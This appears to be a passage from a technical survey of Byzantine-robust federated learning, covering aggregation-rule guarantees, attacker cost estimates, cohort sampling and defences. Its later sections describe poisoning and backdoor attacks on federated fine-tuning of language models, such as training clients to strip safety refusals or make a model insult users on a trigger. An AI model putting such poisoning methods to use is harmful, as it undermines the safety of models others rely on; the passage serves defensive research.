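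Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure the error of an aggregation rule relative to the disagreement between honest clients. A rule has robustness coefficient κ if, for every possible set $S$ of $n-f$ honest clients,

$$\lVert F(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n) - \bar{\Delta}_S \rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert \Delta_i - \bar{\Delta}_S \rVert^2 ,$$

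where $F$ is the rule and $\bar{\Delta}_S$ the average update in $S$. The right-hand side is κ times the variance of the honest updates. In the example with −1, 0 and +1, that variance is 12/49 and the squared error is at least 9/49, so κ cannot be below 0.75. The same construction with other numbers gives $\kappa \ge f/(n-2f)$ for any rule, which grows without limit as $f$ approaches $n/2$.

The next table gives this minimum for ten clients and the values of κ that the known proofs guarantee. The values for the median and trimmed mean come from the formulas of Allouah and colleagues, and those for Krum and Multi-Krum come from Bareilles and colleagues. Krum here is the variant that tolerates any $f < n/2$, and Multi-Krum averages $n-f$ updates.

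| | 1 malicious | 3 malicious | 4 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any rule | 0.13 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 7.9 | 36 |
| Median | 5.1 | 12.3 | 36 |
| Krum | 6.6 | 10.2 | 17.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 2.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 |

The last four rows are worst-case guarantees, and the actual error can be much smaller. In the example with three values of −20, the median's squared error is about 0.27 times the honest variance. But all the guarantees weaken sharply as the number of malicious clients rises from one to four, even though most clients are still honest.

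### Choosing the number in advance

The trimmed mean and Krum need a value for $f$ before training starts, but the server does not know how many clients are malicious, so it has to use an estimate, $\hat f$. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) studies what happens when the estimate is wrong.

Underestimating the number of malicious clients can remove the protection entirely. If the server is configured for two malicious clients when there are three, the trimmed mean leaves one of their three values of −20 in the average and returns −2.53. The malicious clients could make this error as large as they like by sending more extreme values.

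An estimate that is too high keeps the protection but discards useful information. Chen and colleagues prove that a rule built to tolerate $\hat f$ malicious clients has a coefficient of at least

$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}$$

when there are actually $f \le \hat f$. If ten hospitals prepare for three malicious clients and there are none, the minimum is 3/7, or 0.43, while plain averaging would have no error at all. If they prepare for four and there are three, it is 1.33 instead of 0.75.

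The median does not need an estimate, but it still has this drawback. The median of ten values is the same as a trimmed mean that removes four from each end, so a server that uses it always guards against four malicious clients. Chen and colleagues recommend an estimate that is never below the true number and as little above it as possible. To follow this advice, the server's operator needs evidence of how many clients an attacker could control, and the updates alone do not provide it.

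### When honest clients hold different data

The theorems of Blanchard et al. and Yin et al. assume that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. Real clients rarely do, and a robust rule may then treat an unusual honest client as if it were malicious. Suppose the name of a rare drug appears only in the notes of three of the ten hospitals. Updates from those three would raise a parameter by 0.5 so that the model can produce the name, while updates from the other seven would leave it at 0. Plain averaging raises the parameter by 0.15. The median and the trimmed mean with $f = 3$ both leave it at 0, so the model may not learn the name even though every hospital is honest.

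Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, observed this effect in an experiment with no attackers. They changed the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits so that half of the data belonged to one class, a quarter to another, and so on. With rules such as the median and Krum, the model learned only the two most common of the ten classes. They also prove that these rules can fail to find the best model, however many clients take part. They warn against using the rules when gradients include rare but large values, which they consider typical of language tasks.

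Differences between clients also lower the share of malicious clients that any method can tolerate. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe the differences with two numbers, $G$ and $B$. Let $g_i$ be honest client $i$'s gradient, $\bar g$ the average over the honest clients and $H$ the set of honest clients. They assume that

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\lVert g_i - \bar g\rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\lVert \bar g\rVert^2$$

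for every possible setting of the model's parameters. $G$ covers the disagreement that remains even where the honest gradients average to zero, and $B$ covers disagreement that grows with the average gradient. Under this assumption, they prove that robust training is possible only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2}.$$

The limit follows from the robustness coefficient κ of the best possible aggregation rule. The rule's squared error is at most κ times the honest variance. When $G$ is negligible, this bound is $\kappa B^2 \lVert \bar g\rVert^2$, so the error is guaranteed to be smaller than the gradient only if $\kappa B^2 < 1$. Otherwise, the server may be unable to determine which direction reduces the loss. Substituting the smallest possible κ, $f/(n-2f)$, gives the limit above. Allouah and colleagues show that no other method can exceed this limit either, by constructing two sets of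 honest clients that the server cannot distinguish.

If $B = 0$, the limit is one half. It falls to a third at $B = 1$ and to a tenth at $B^2 = 8$. Three malicious hospitals among ten are therefore tolerable only if $B^2$ is below 1.33. The guarantees for actual rules are much weaker. The trimmed mean has a κ of 7.9 in this case, so $\kappa B^2 < 1$ holds only if $B^2$ is below 0.13.

In one of their experiments, ten honest clients each held images of a single MNIST digit, and between one and nine malicious clients sent gradients with the sign reversed. The researchers tried the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates). Every rule failed once there were four malicious clients, which put the malicious share above a quarter. This is an extreme case, since real clients usually have some kinds of data in common. It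 is also hard to know what share of malicious clients a particular federation can tolerate, because Allouah and colleagues could only approximate $G$ and $B$ even for this simple model.

Below the limit, differences between clients still leave an error that more training cannot remove. It is at least of order

$$\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2 ,$$

so it grows with the disagreement $G^2$ and rises steeply near the limit.

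Some defences first make the honest updates more alike. *Fixing by Mixing* proposes nearest neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. In the example with three values of −20, mixing turns all seven honest values into 1.014 and the malicious ones into −8.04, so their median is exactly the honest average. Mixing also gives a much better guarantee for large federations with few malicious clients. When 10 of 1,000 clients are malicious, the median's κ falls from about 4.1 to 0.41. When three of ten are malicious, however, the same formula gives 45, worse than the 12.3 for the median alone.

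Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, propose a different first step, in which the server divides the updates into small random groups and passes each group's average to the robust rule. Averaging reduces the differences between honest groups, but one malicious client can spoil its group's average. If the server pairs ten clients at random and three are malicious, there is a two-in-three chance that those three land in different pairs. They then spoil three of the five averages, which leaves the robust rule without an honest majority. Bucketing therefore needs a larger honest majority among the clients than the robust rule needs among the groups.

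### Small biases over many rounds

A rule that limits the damage in one round may not limit it over hundreds of rounds. Baruch and colleagues' attack hides a small shift within the normal variation of honest updates, and malicious clients can repeat it in the same direction every round. If honest gradients deviate from the true gradient by about $\sigma$ and a fraction $\delta$ of the clients is malicious, the bias per round can be of order $\sigma\sqrt{\delta}$, according to *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024).

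A model with one parameter $w$ shows how the bias builds up. Suppose the loss is $\frac{\mu}{2}(w - w^*)^2$, where $w^*$ is the best value and μ measures how steeply the loss curves. The honest gradient is $\mu(w - w^*)$. If the adversary adds a constant bias $b$ to it, the parameter drifts until the two cancel, at a distance of $b/\mu$ from the best value. The loss there exceeds the minimum by $b^2/(2\mu)$. With $b = \sigma\sqrt{\delta}$, the excess is

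$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{2\mu}.$$

For σ = 1, δ = 0.3 and μ = 0.1, the bias is 0.55 per round, but the parameter ends up 5.5 away from its best value. The flatter the loss, the further the parameter drifts before the honest clients' gradients offset the bias.

In *Learning from History*, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that an error of order $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$ is unavoidable for any method that ignores which client sent each update, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. The theorem requires a minimum number of malicious clients (23 for 100 rounds), so it does not formally cover a federation of ten hospitals. But the drift in the one-parameter example does not depend on this minimum.

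Karimireddy and colleagues propose momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of only the latest one. Averaging partly cancels random noise, which makes a bias in a constant direction easier to see. If the running average keeps 90% of its old value in each round and the model changes slowly, the noise shrinks to less than a quarter of its original size. They prove that momentum combined with a suitable robust rule brings training close to a good model when clients have similar data. Momentum cannot cancel lasting differences between clients' data, because these do not change at random from round to round.

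*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* instead reduces the bias with multi-level Monte Carlo, a technique that combines estimates from smaller and larger batches. It applies this technique to gradients that the server has already aggregated with a robust rule.

The guarantee for momentum also requires the same clients to be malicious throughout training. If the adversary can control a different set in each round, Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound applies to every algorithm, including those that keep a history. They suggest that participants register in advance, perhaps with identification, so that an adversary cannot pose as somebody else or as several clients. Ten hospitals under contract can easily do this. A phone that takes part in training two or three times can register too, but it has almost no history to average. Permissionless training does not vet participants at all.

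## How many clients an attacker could control

The number of malicious clients that a server should prepare for depends on how many an attacker could afford to control. An attacker may control only a small fraction of one percent of the clients when they are phones, but if the clients are ten hospitals, a single malicious one is already 10%.

### The cost of taking over phones

Papers on untargeted poisoning usually assume that 20 to 50% of the clients are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this far too high for consumer devices and put the practical limit at 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones, compared with a million at 0.1% and 100,000 at 0.01%.

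To control the training software on phones, an attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or break into a popular app and use it to reach the phones that run it. At that price, 250 million phones would cost $6.25 billion and 100,000 would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to hide the phones from malware scanners and tampering checks, and might need engineers to keep the malicious training code working as the app changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that the same access would let the attacker steal passwords, commit bank fraud or demand ransoms. An insider at the app's maker might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but would then probably control the server too, which the usual threat model for poisoning rules out.

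The two limits are expert judgements that Shejwalkar and colleagues took from surveys and from discussions among specialists. The researchers also assume that the operator already blocks Sybil attacks, in which one attacker registers as many clients. In their view, an operator that cannot keep out millions of fake accounts should fix that before using federated learning.

The cost also depends on how many phones train a particular model, which can be far fewer than the number of installations. Xu and colleagues estimated that the smallest population for one of Google's keyboard models was 0.8 million phones. At $25 each, 0.01% of that population (80 phones) costs $2,000 and 1% (8,000 phones) costs $200,000. A well-funded attacker could afford the hardware, but would still have to pass the same checks and make the phones look like those of ordinary users of the right language.

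### Accuracy when few clients are malicious

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated attacks at these percentages on a server that uses plain averaging. They used handwritten characters (FEMNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10) and shopping records (Purchase), with 25 or 50 clients per round. The table gives the model's accuracy.

| Dataset | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
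|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The researchers conclude that training on consumer devices is highly robust even without a robust aggregation rule. Their results date from 2021, and none of the models processes language. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs Gboard, so they knew production systems well but also had an interest in the conclusion.

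The figures for model poisoning are hard to interpret. On FEMNIST, the paper's table implies a loss of 10 points, but a later passage gives about 2. The two also differ on data poisoning, with a loss of 2 points in the table and about 5 in the later passage. The other two datasets have 1,000 and 5,000 clients, so 0.01% is less than one client (0.1 and 0.5 of a client, respectively).

How they measured accuracy matters more. They recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. Their attack on plain averaging multiplies the malicious update by an enormous number, such as 10²⁰, so it can destroy the model the first time the server selects a compromised client. On FEMNIST, with 50 clients per round and 0.01% of clients compromised, the server selects one on average once in 200 rounds. The highest accuracy may therefore come from a round before the attack. This is a fair measure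 if the server tests every version of the model and keeps the best one, but it does not show that training survived the attack.

The small cohorts also helped. If 0.01% of phones are compromised, the chance that a cohort of 6,500, the minimum for Google's keyboard models, contains at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.9999^{6500} \approx 48\%.$$

Under plain averaging, the attack would probably succeed within the first few rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that larger cohorts strengthen this particular attack.

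A robust aggregation rule largely removes the problem. With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, the attacks reduce accuracy by at most 1 point at the realistic percentages. In a longer test, with 0.1% of clients compromised for 5,000 rounds, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy and norm bounding lost less than 5 points. These results are good evidence that a defence that takes little compute is enough against untargeted attacks by very few clients, but much weaker evidence that a server needs no defence.

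The effect of data poisoning depends on how much data each malicious client holds. Shejwalkar and colleagues gave each malicious client 20,000 to 50,000 mislabelled examples, while an honest client had about 20 examples on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. When they limited each malicious client's dataset to 100 times the average honest client's, data poisoning had a negligible effect on the robust aggregation rules. With plain averaging, the effect still varied by dataset.

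In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) trained a small recurrent network on posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, treating each of 342,477 users as a client. They report that an untargeted attack had no effect on plain averaging. The server selected 50 users in each of 1,500 rounds, so a given user had about a one-in-five chance of ever taking part.

None of these tests measured backdoors, which may need fewer clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 of 80,000 participants to insert their word-prediction backdoor by model poisoning. That is 0.01%, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for such attacks. Data poisoning needed 400 participants, or 0.5%, which is five times Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit for data poisoning.

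### From the population to the cohort

An aggregation rule works on the clients in one round, so the share of malicious clients in the population is only a starting point. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of a large population is malicious and the server draws $n$ clients at random. The number of malicious clients in the cohort, $X$, then follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(X = x) = \binom{n}{x}\alpha^x(1-\alpha)^{n-x}.$$

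A cohort can lack an honest majority even when the population has a clear one. If 30% of clients are malicious, a cohort of ten has at least five malicious members, leaving no honest majority, in about 15% of rounds. That is an average of about 150 rounds in 1,000. If 10% of clients are malicious, this happens in about 0.16% of rounds, an average of one or two in 1,000, and the chance of at least one such round in 1,000 is 80%.

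Larger cohorts are much safer. The next table gives the chance that at least half of a cohort is malicious.

| Cohort | 10% malicious | 30% malicious | 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16% | 15% | 37% |
| 50 | under 0.0001% | 0.24% | 9.8% |
| 100 | under 0.0001% | 0.002% | 2.7% |

A standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, shows how large the cohort has to be. For $\alpha < 1/2$,

$$P(X \ge n/2) \le \big(4\alpha(1-\alpha)\big)^{n/2}.$$

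To keep the chance of even one bad round in $T$ rounds below $\delta$, it is enough to choose

$$n \ge \frac{2\ln(T/\delta)}{\ln\frac{1}{4\alpha(1-\alpha)}} .$$

For 1,000 rounds and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives a cohort of 23 clients if 10% of the population is malicious, 133 if 30% is, and 565 if 40% is. The required size grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so longer training adds little.

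The server's aggregation rule also has to tolerate more malicious clients than the average cohort contains. If 30% of clients are malicious, a cohort of ten has three malicious clients on average, but four or more in 35% of rounds. In those rounds, a trimmed mean that removes three values from each end could leave a malicious value in the average. If 10% of clients are malicious, a cohort has four or more in 1.3% of rounds.

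These calculations assume that the server draws clients at random and that malicious clients are no more likely than others to be available. But an attacker can keep its own phones idle, charging and on Wi-Fi all day, so it may control a larger share of the cohorts than of the population.

### How often an attacker gets selected

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* criticizes attack papers for overestimating participation and gives two examples in support, both with 100 clients and a cohort of ten.

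The first concerns an attack that needs at least four malicious clients in a round. The paper calculates that the attacker must compromise 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of this, which is correct if the server can draw the same client twice. If the server draws ten different clients, 69 are enough. The 99% requirement matters more than this correction. If 20 of the 100 clients are malicious, the cohort includes four or more of them in about 11% of rounds, which may be enough for an attack that does not have to succeed every time.

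The second example is an attack lasting five consecutive rounds. The paper puts its chance at 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and calls it "almost impossible". That is correct for one particular client and five particular rounds. But if ten of the 100 clients work together, the server has a 67% chance of selecting at least one of them in any given round and about a 13% chance of doing so in all five. Over 500 rounds, a run of five such rounds is almost certain. The example therefore shows that an attack is unrealistic only if the same client has to send every malicious update.

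Random selection is still an obstacle for the attacker. The ten colluding clients fill only one in ten places in the cohort on average, and they cannot choose when they take part. An attack that needs a majority of the cohort, or a particular client at a particular time, will therefore usually fail.

### Testing backdoors under less ideal conditions

The same paper introduces TFLlib, a framework for testing attacks in a more realistic setting. The experiments again use 100 clients and draw ten at random per round, with between 1 and 10% of clients malicious. The server uses plain averaging without a robust defence. This is a reasonable way to test current practice, because only three of the 14 platforms the paper lists offer a robust rule such as Krum.

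The tests use two image, two tabular and two text datasets. The text tasks are sorting news articles by topic (AGNews) and judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB). For both, the clients trained TinyBERT, a small language model, for 500 rounds. Each attack ran under "ideal" conditions, where clients had similar data, equal computing power and reliable connections, and under "practical" conditions, where all three varied between clients.

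The paper measures a backdoor by its average attack success rate over the last 10% of rounds, so that an attack doesn't score well just because it happens to work in the final round. It also reports how much the rate fluctuates and how accurate the model is on ordinary inputs, since an operator may notice an attack that ruins the model.

Several attacks worked almost perfectly on many datasets under ideal conditions. Under practical conditions, they weakened most on tabular data. On hospital discharge records, three of the four attacks succeeded much less often, and only the one that uses rare inputs as triggers remained consistently effective. On shopping records, an attack that splits its trigger among several clients reached a high success rate at one particular percentage of malicious clients, but the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed at that percentage too. Adding more malicious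 clients did not always help the attacker.

On both text datasets, by contrast, several attacks kept high success rates under practical conditions. This is evidence that backdoors can still work against language models in realistic federations. However, TinyBERT only assigns labels, so the results do not show how well the attacks would work on a model that writes text.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of assuming fewer attackers, because the percentage of malicious clients runs from 1 to 10% in both the ideal and practical settings. As the paper defines them, the settings differ in the clients' data, computing power and connections. The paper also excludes scaled-up updates as too conspicuous. Model replacement, one of the attacks tested, depends on scaling, so its weak results are unsurprising if the exclusion applies to it.

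Even the practical setting gives an attacker more opportunity than one compromised phone would. In a federation of 100 clients, an attacker with 1% controls one client, which takes part in about 50 of the 500 rounds and makes up a tenth of the cohort each time. The average phone in Google's Japanese keyboard training took part about twice, each time in a cohort of 6,500. The benchmark more closely resembles a federation of organisations in which only some are selected each round. It also omits its results for untargeted attacks, so it doesn't confirm or contradict Shejwalkar and colleagues' findings on them.

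### Fake clients are much cheaper

The low percentages for phones are based on the assumption that an attacker must take over real devices. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares such an attacker with one that can register its own clients. A compromised client is a real participant that the attacker has taken over, along with its data. Fake clients are created by the attacker, perhaps with software that imitates a phone, and many can run on one computer, but they have no real data.

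They agree that services such as Gboard can keep out large numbers of fake clients, but they think applications built on other companies' software are more vulnerable. For these applications, they propose a hybrid attacker that compromises a few real clients and uses their data to make its fake clients more convincing.

A simple attack with fake clients needs no data. The attacker picks a randomly initialised model $w'$, which is about as accurate as guessing, and in each round every fake client sends

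$$\lambda(w' - w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is the current shared model and $\lambda$ a large number. This pulls the shared model towards the useless one. The hybrid attacker instead trains an image generator on the stolen data and gives each fake client a set of synthetic images. It uses these to estimate what honest updates look like, and then searches for a harmful update that the aggregation rule will accept.

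Mozaffari and colleagues assume that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in 100 such devices runs the target application. A fake client then costs $1, and a compromised client costs $100 because the attacker has to buy 100 devices to find one with the right data. A hybrid attacker with $m$ malicious clients, of which $m'$ are compromised and the rest are fake, pays the larger of $100m'$ and $m$ dollars, since the devices without the application can serve as fake clients.

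They tested these attackers on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 original clients, of which the server selected 25 per round. The table below gives the model's highest accuracy, in per cent, when about 10% of all clients are malicious. The hybrid attackers had one or five compromised clients and more than 100 fake ones.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | Fake ($112) | Hybrid, one compromised ($111) | Hybrid, five compromised ($500) | Compromised ($10,000) |
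|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 76 | 49 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Trimmed mean | 84 | 44 | 29 | 28 | 28 |
| Multi-Krum | 83 | 82 | 48 | 36 | 34 |
| Norm bounding | 79 | 53 | 49 | 45 | 42 |

Against the median or the trimmed mean, the hybrid attacker did almost as much damage with one compromised client for $111 as 100 compromised clients did for $10,000. Multi-Krum easily excluded fake clients created without knowledge of the data, but not those based on a single real client. The synthetic images made the attack stronger by making the attacker's estimates more varied. When the fake clients reused the data of five compromised ones instead, Multi-Krum lost only 6.5 points rather than 48.

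The dollar amounts depend on assumed prices and on the small size of the federation. To make up a share $\alpha$ of all clients, an attacker must add $\alpha N/(1-\alpha)$ fake clients to $N$ honest ones. A 10% share takes 112 fake clients against 1,000 honest ones, but 111,112 against a million. A half share takes as many fake clients as there are honest ones, so if registration is open and each fake client costs $1, an attacker can end an honest majority of 1,000 real clients for $1,000.

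The damage also varies with the task. On FEMNIST, with 10% fake clients and median aggregation, accuracy fell only from about 84% to 82%. Mozaffari and colleagues tested only images, but the first step of the hybrid attack may be easier with text. They note that an attacker doesn't need the compromised clients if it has public data similar to the clients' data. Such data often exists for chat messages or film reviews, and an attacker can generate more with a language model.

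The results also show the limits of norm bounding. In this experiment, honest updates shrank during training and eventually fell below the threshold. Malicious updates stayed at the threshold, so their influence grew, especially after about round 1,500 of 2,000. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 increased accuracy from 79% to 84% when there was no attack, but at the higher threshold, compromising 10% of clients reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing. Norm bounding was enough when Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed very few malicious clients, but an operator that cannot limit registration has no reason to make that assumption.

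In an open pre-training run, an attacker can add fake clients with little computation only if the server accepts updates without checking that someone did the training. If the server checks, the attacker must spend computing time on each additional client.

### Do contracts protect a federation of hospitals?

In a federation of ten hospitals, the share of malicious clients is either zero or at least 10%, so percentages such as 0.1% don't apply. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that the share will normally be zero for model poisoning, because the organisations have signed contracts and employ professionals to maintain their systems. A member that attacks the model risks a lawsuit, and one that hacks another member risks prosecution. They also argue that a model-poisoning attacker, unlike an intruder who steals data and leaves, has to change the training software and stay in the system.

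Contracts probably deter a hospital's management from sabotage, and they rule out fake clients by identifying the members. But a contract binds the organisation, and the attacker may be an employee or an outsider who has broken in. The contract deters these attackers only if somebody can discover the attack and trace it. A backdoor that only a certain phrase triggers may stay hidden for a long time, and if the hospitals use secure aggregation, the server has no record of which hospital sent it.

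The attacker also does not have to participate for long. Fine-tuning may take only 100 rounds, and model replacement can plant a backdoor in one round if the server does not limit the size of updates.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested data poisoning in a federation of 50 organisations with many users each. They assumed a small percentage of users supplied poisoned data, either spread across all the organisations or concentrated in a few. Neither arrangement had much effect, even with plain averaging. The attacks were untargeted, however, and 50 organisations dilute one poisoned member five times as much as ten hospitals would.

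Suppose, for illustration, that each of the ten hospitals has a 5% chance of being under an attacker's control during training, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is malicious is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, while the chance that five or more are is about one in 16,000. Contracts and professional security can therefore make an honest majority very likely, but they don't justify assuming that every hospital is honest.

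The calculation fails if the hospitals share a weakness. If all ten run training software from the same supplier, an attacker that compromises the supplier may control all ten clients. The same is true of phones that run the same popular app. Assuming an honest majority is much safer when an attacker has to break into each client separately, and we can't tell whether it does from the number of clients alone.

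### Which percentage to test

Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that earlier papers chose high percentages of malicious clients mainly to study the worst case. This is reasonable because an operator cannot list every future attacker, and a flaw in one app could give an attacker control of many phones at once. A defence that works with 20% malicious clients leaves a margin for attacks the operator did not foresee.

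The margin requires more computation, however. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, so a cohort of 5,000 clients requires about 12.5 million comparisons in each round, while norm bounding measures each update once. If the operator has good evidence that an attacker controls only a few clients in a million, the extra computation may bring little benefit.

Published tests have other weaknesses besides unrealistic percentages. Khan and colleagues examined 50 papers on defences and found that many used tests that make a defence look better than it is. About 30% used only MNIST, on which models resist attacks even without a defence, about half gave all clients similar data, and about 40% tested only simple attacks. However, about 40% exaggerated the threat by using a slower training method that gives the attacker more rounds to do damage. Only 24% tested a federation of many devices, and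 only 4% reported results for individual clients, so most of the papers could not show whether a defence harmed honest clients with unusual data.

Khan and colleagues themselves assume 20% malicious clients in most of their experiments, to make their results comparable with earlier work. That is 20 of the 100 clients in their CIFAR-10 test, but it would be 200 million phones in a federation of all Gboard installations.

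## Malicious clients in the fine-tuning of language models

Most of the experiments described so far used image classifiers, where an attack succeeds if the model gives more wrong labels. When organisations fine-tune a chatbot together, an attacker may instead want the model to answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse, to refuse harmless ones, or to insert a particular phrase. These attacks don't have to make the model worse at its ordinary work, so a test of ordinary accuracy may not reveal them.

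The updates are usually LoRA adapters, and they come from a small number of clients whose texts differ widely. A cancer hospital and a children's hospital, for example, write different notes.

### Training on harmful answers

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) described a simple attack in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models*, and later work on this problem builds on their paper. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and responses. The attack is a form of data poisoning in which malicious clients train on pairs that teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

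*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on two current open models. Ten clients held 500 examples each, and the server drew three of them at random in each of 100 rounds. Honest clients trained on logs of real conversations with chatbots, and malicious clients trained on harmful questions and answers. The researchers then sent the models harmful requests and scored the answers with a pattern-matching check for forbidden content and with MD-Judge, which uses a language model to classify answers. Higher scores mean safer answers on both.

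The next table gives the scores for one pair of datasets, with plain averaging. The last column is the chance that at least two of the three clients in a round are malicious.

| Malicious clients | Llama 3.1 8B, patterns | Llama, MD-Judge | Qwen 2.5 7B, patterns | Qwen, MD-Judge | Rounds with a malicious majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 90.77 | 75.77 | 97.69 | 96.15 | 0% |
| 2 of 10 | 60.77 | 20.77 | 77.69 | 66.92 | 7% |
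| 3 of 10 | 51.73 | 14.81 | 60.77 | 44.23 | 18% |
| 4 of 10 | 43.27 | 7.31 | 55.00 | 39.81 | 33% |
| 5 of 10 | 45.77 | 7.69 | 39.04 | 24.42 | 50% |

Two malicious clients were enough to remove most of Llama's safe behaviour as measured by MD-Judge, though the loss appears smaller when measured by pattern matching. Llama's score on ordinary questions rose from 2.72 to 3.18 on a ten-point scale, so an operator who monitored only the quality of ordinary answers would have seen no sign of the attack.

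### When honest clients disagree more than malicious ones

With three malicious clients, robust aggregation barely improved Llama's pattern-matching score, which was 51.73 with plain averaging, 51.54 with the trimmed mean, and 60.19 with Multi-Krum. Tao and colleagues also tried five newer rules, the best of which reached 61.73.

The small cohort of three clients explains part of this. Seven of the ten clients were honest, but the cohort lacked an honest majority in about 18 of the 100 rounds. Krum's original proof requires more than $2f + 2$ clients in a round to tolerate $f$ malicious ones, so it does not cover even one malicious client in a cohort of three.

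*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested defences under easier conditions. All ten clients took part in every round, and at most four were malicious. The malicious clients poisoned half of their data to plant backdoors and multiplied their updates by 1.2. In one test, the backdoor was meant to make Llama 2 insult the user whenever the prompt contained a trigger. With plain averaging, it worked for 44 to 92% of triggered prompts, depending on the type of trigger. With a rule that gives distant updates less weight, it worked for 47 to 91%. FLAME, a defence that clusters similar updates and discards the rest, caught only 16% of the malicious updates and discarded about half of the honest ones.

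These defences treat an update that differs from the others as suspicious. But honest clients train on different texts, while malicious clients all train the model to give the same response to the same trigger. The malicious updates can therefore resemble each other closely even if the attackers never communicate.

A calculation shows how this misleads Krum. Suppose all ten updates have length 1, as they roughly might if every client trains for the same number of steps. The squared distance between two updates is then $2 - 2c$, where $c$ is their cosine similarity. Let $c$ be 0.9 between any two of the three malicious clients and 0.2 for every other pair, which gives squared distances of 0.2 and 1.6. Krum adds up the distances to each client's five nearest neighbours:

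- An honest client scores 5 × 1.6 = 8.
- A malicious client scores 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 1.6 = 5.2.

Krum selects the update with the lowest score, which here is malicious. If Multi-Krum averages the seven lowest-scoring updates, it keeps all three malicious updates and only four honest ones, which raises the malicious share of the average from 30% to 43%. The proof for Krum does not cover this case because it assumes that honest updates differ little from one another.

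FedGraph, the defence Chen and colleagues propose, looks for unusual agreement instead. The server links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates exceeds 0.8. It then clusters the clients by their place in the resulting network (how many links each has, how often it connects other clients and how close it is to the rest) and gives outliers no weight. A cluster must contain more than half of the clients, so FedGraph still relies on an honest majority. In the test with insults, it caught 95.5% of the malicious updates, wrongly excluded 2.3% of the honest ones and reduced the backdoor's success to zero.

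Agreement is harder to detect when there are few attackers. With one malicious client among ten, FedGraph caught it only 30 to 40% of the time. Chen and colleagues respond that a single client's attack is weak anyway, since under plain averaging it worked for only about 10% of triggered prompts. But that figure is a mean of results ranging from 0 to 37%. In a test with three malicious clients and a trigger that gave the current year, FedGraph caught only 17% of their updates, and the backdoor worked 34% of the time, slightly more often than without a defence.

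FedGraph's attack success rates are below 10% in the paper's summary, but several of its results are higher. For example, with the same kind of trigger and four malicious clients, Llama still answered 21% of harmful requests. It is also unclear how usable the models were. Their perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, was 353 with FedGraph and more than 250,000 with plain averaging. A working model of this size usually stays well below 100. When the attackers doubled their updates instead of multiplying them by 1.2, the model collapsed and repeated "2024". This suggests that heavily scaled-up updates are harder to hide in a language model than in an image classifier.

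### A classifier trained on malicious updates

Tao and colleagues avoid comparing clients with each other. Before federated training begins, they simulate honest and malicious clients and record how the $B$ matrices in the model's first layer change. They then fit a simple classifier, which they call a probe, to these labelled examples. If $x$ is the change in the first-layer $B$ matrices, rescaled to length 1, the probe gives the client the score

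$$s = \sigma(a^\top x + c),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the fitting determines $a$ and $c$. A score of 0.8 or more counts as malicious.

The defence has three versions. The step-level version scores the adapter after each of the client's ten training steps and gives the client more weight if more of its steps look honest. The client-level version scores only the finished update. In the shadow-level version, the client also trains a second adapter, which the server uses for detection but never adds to the model. A client whose shadow adapter fails the check at three of ten steps keeps $0.7^7$, or 8%, of its normal weight.

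The table compares pattern-matching scores when three of ten clients are malicious, for the same pair of datasets as before.

| Aggregation | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 51.73 | 60.77 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.19 | 72.88 |
| Best of five newer rules | 61.73 | 80.58 |
| Step-level probe | 88.85 | 70.38 |
| Client-level probe | 84.42 | 69.04 |
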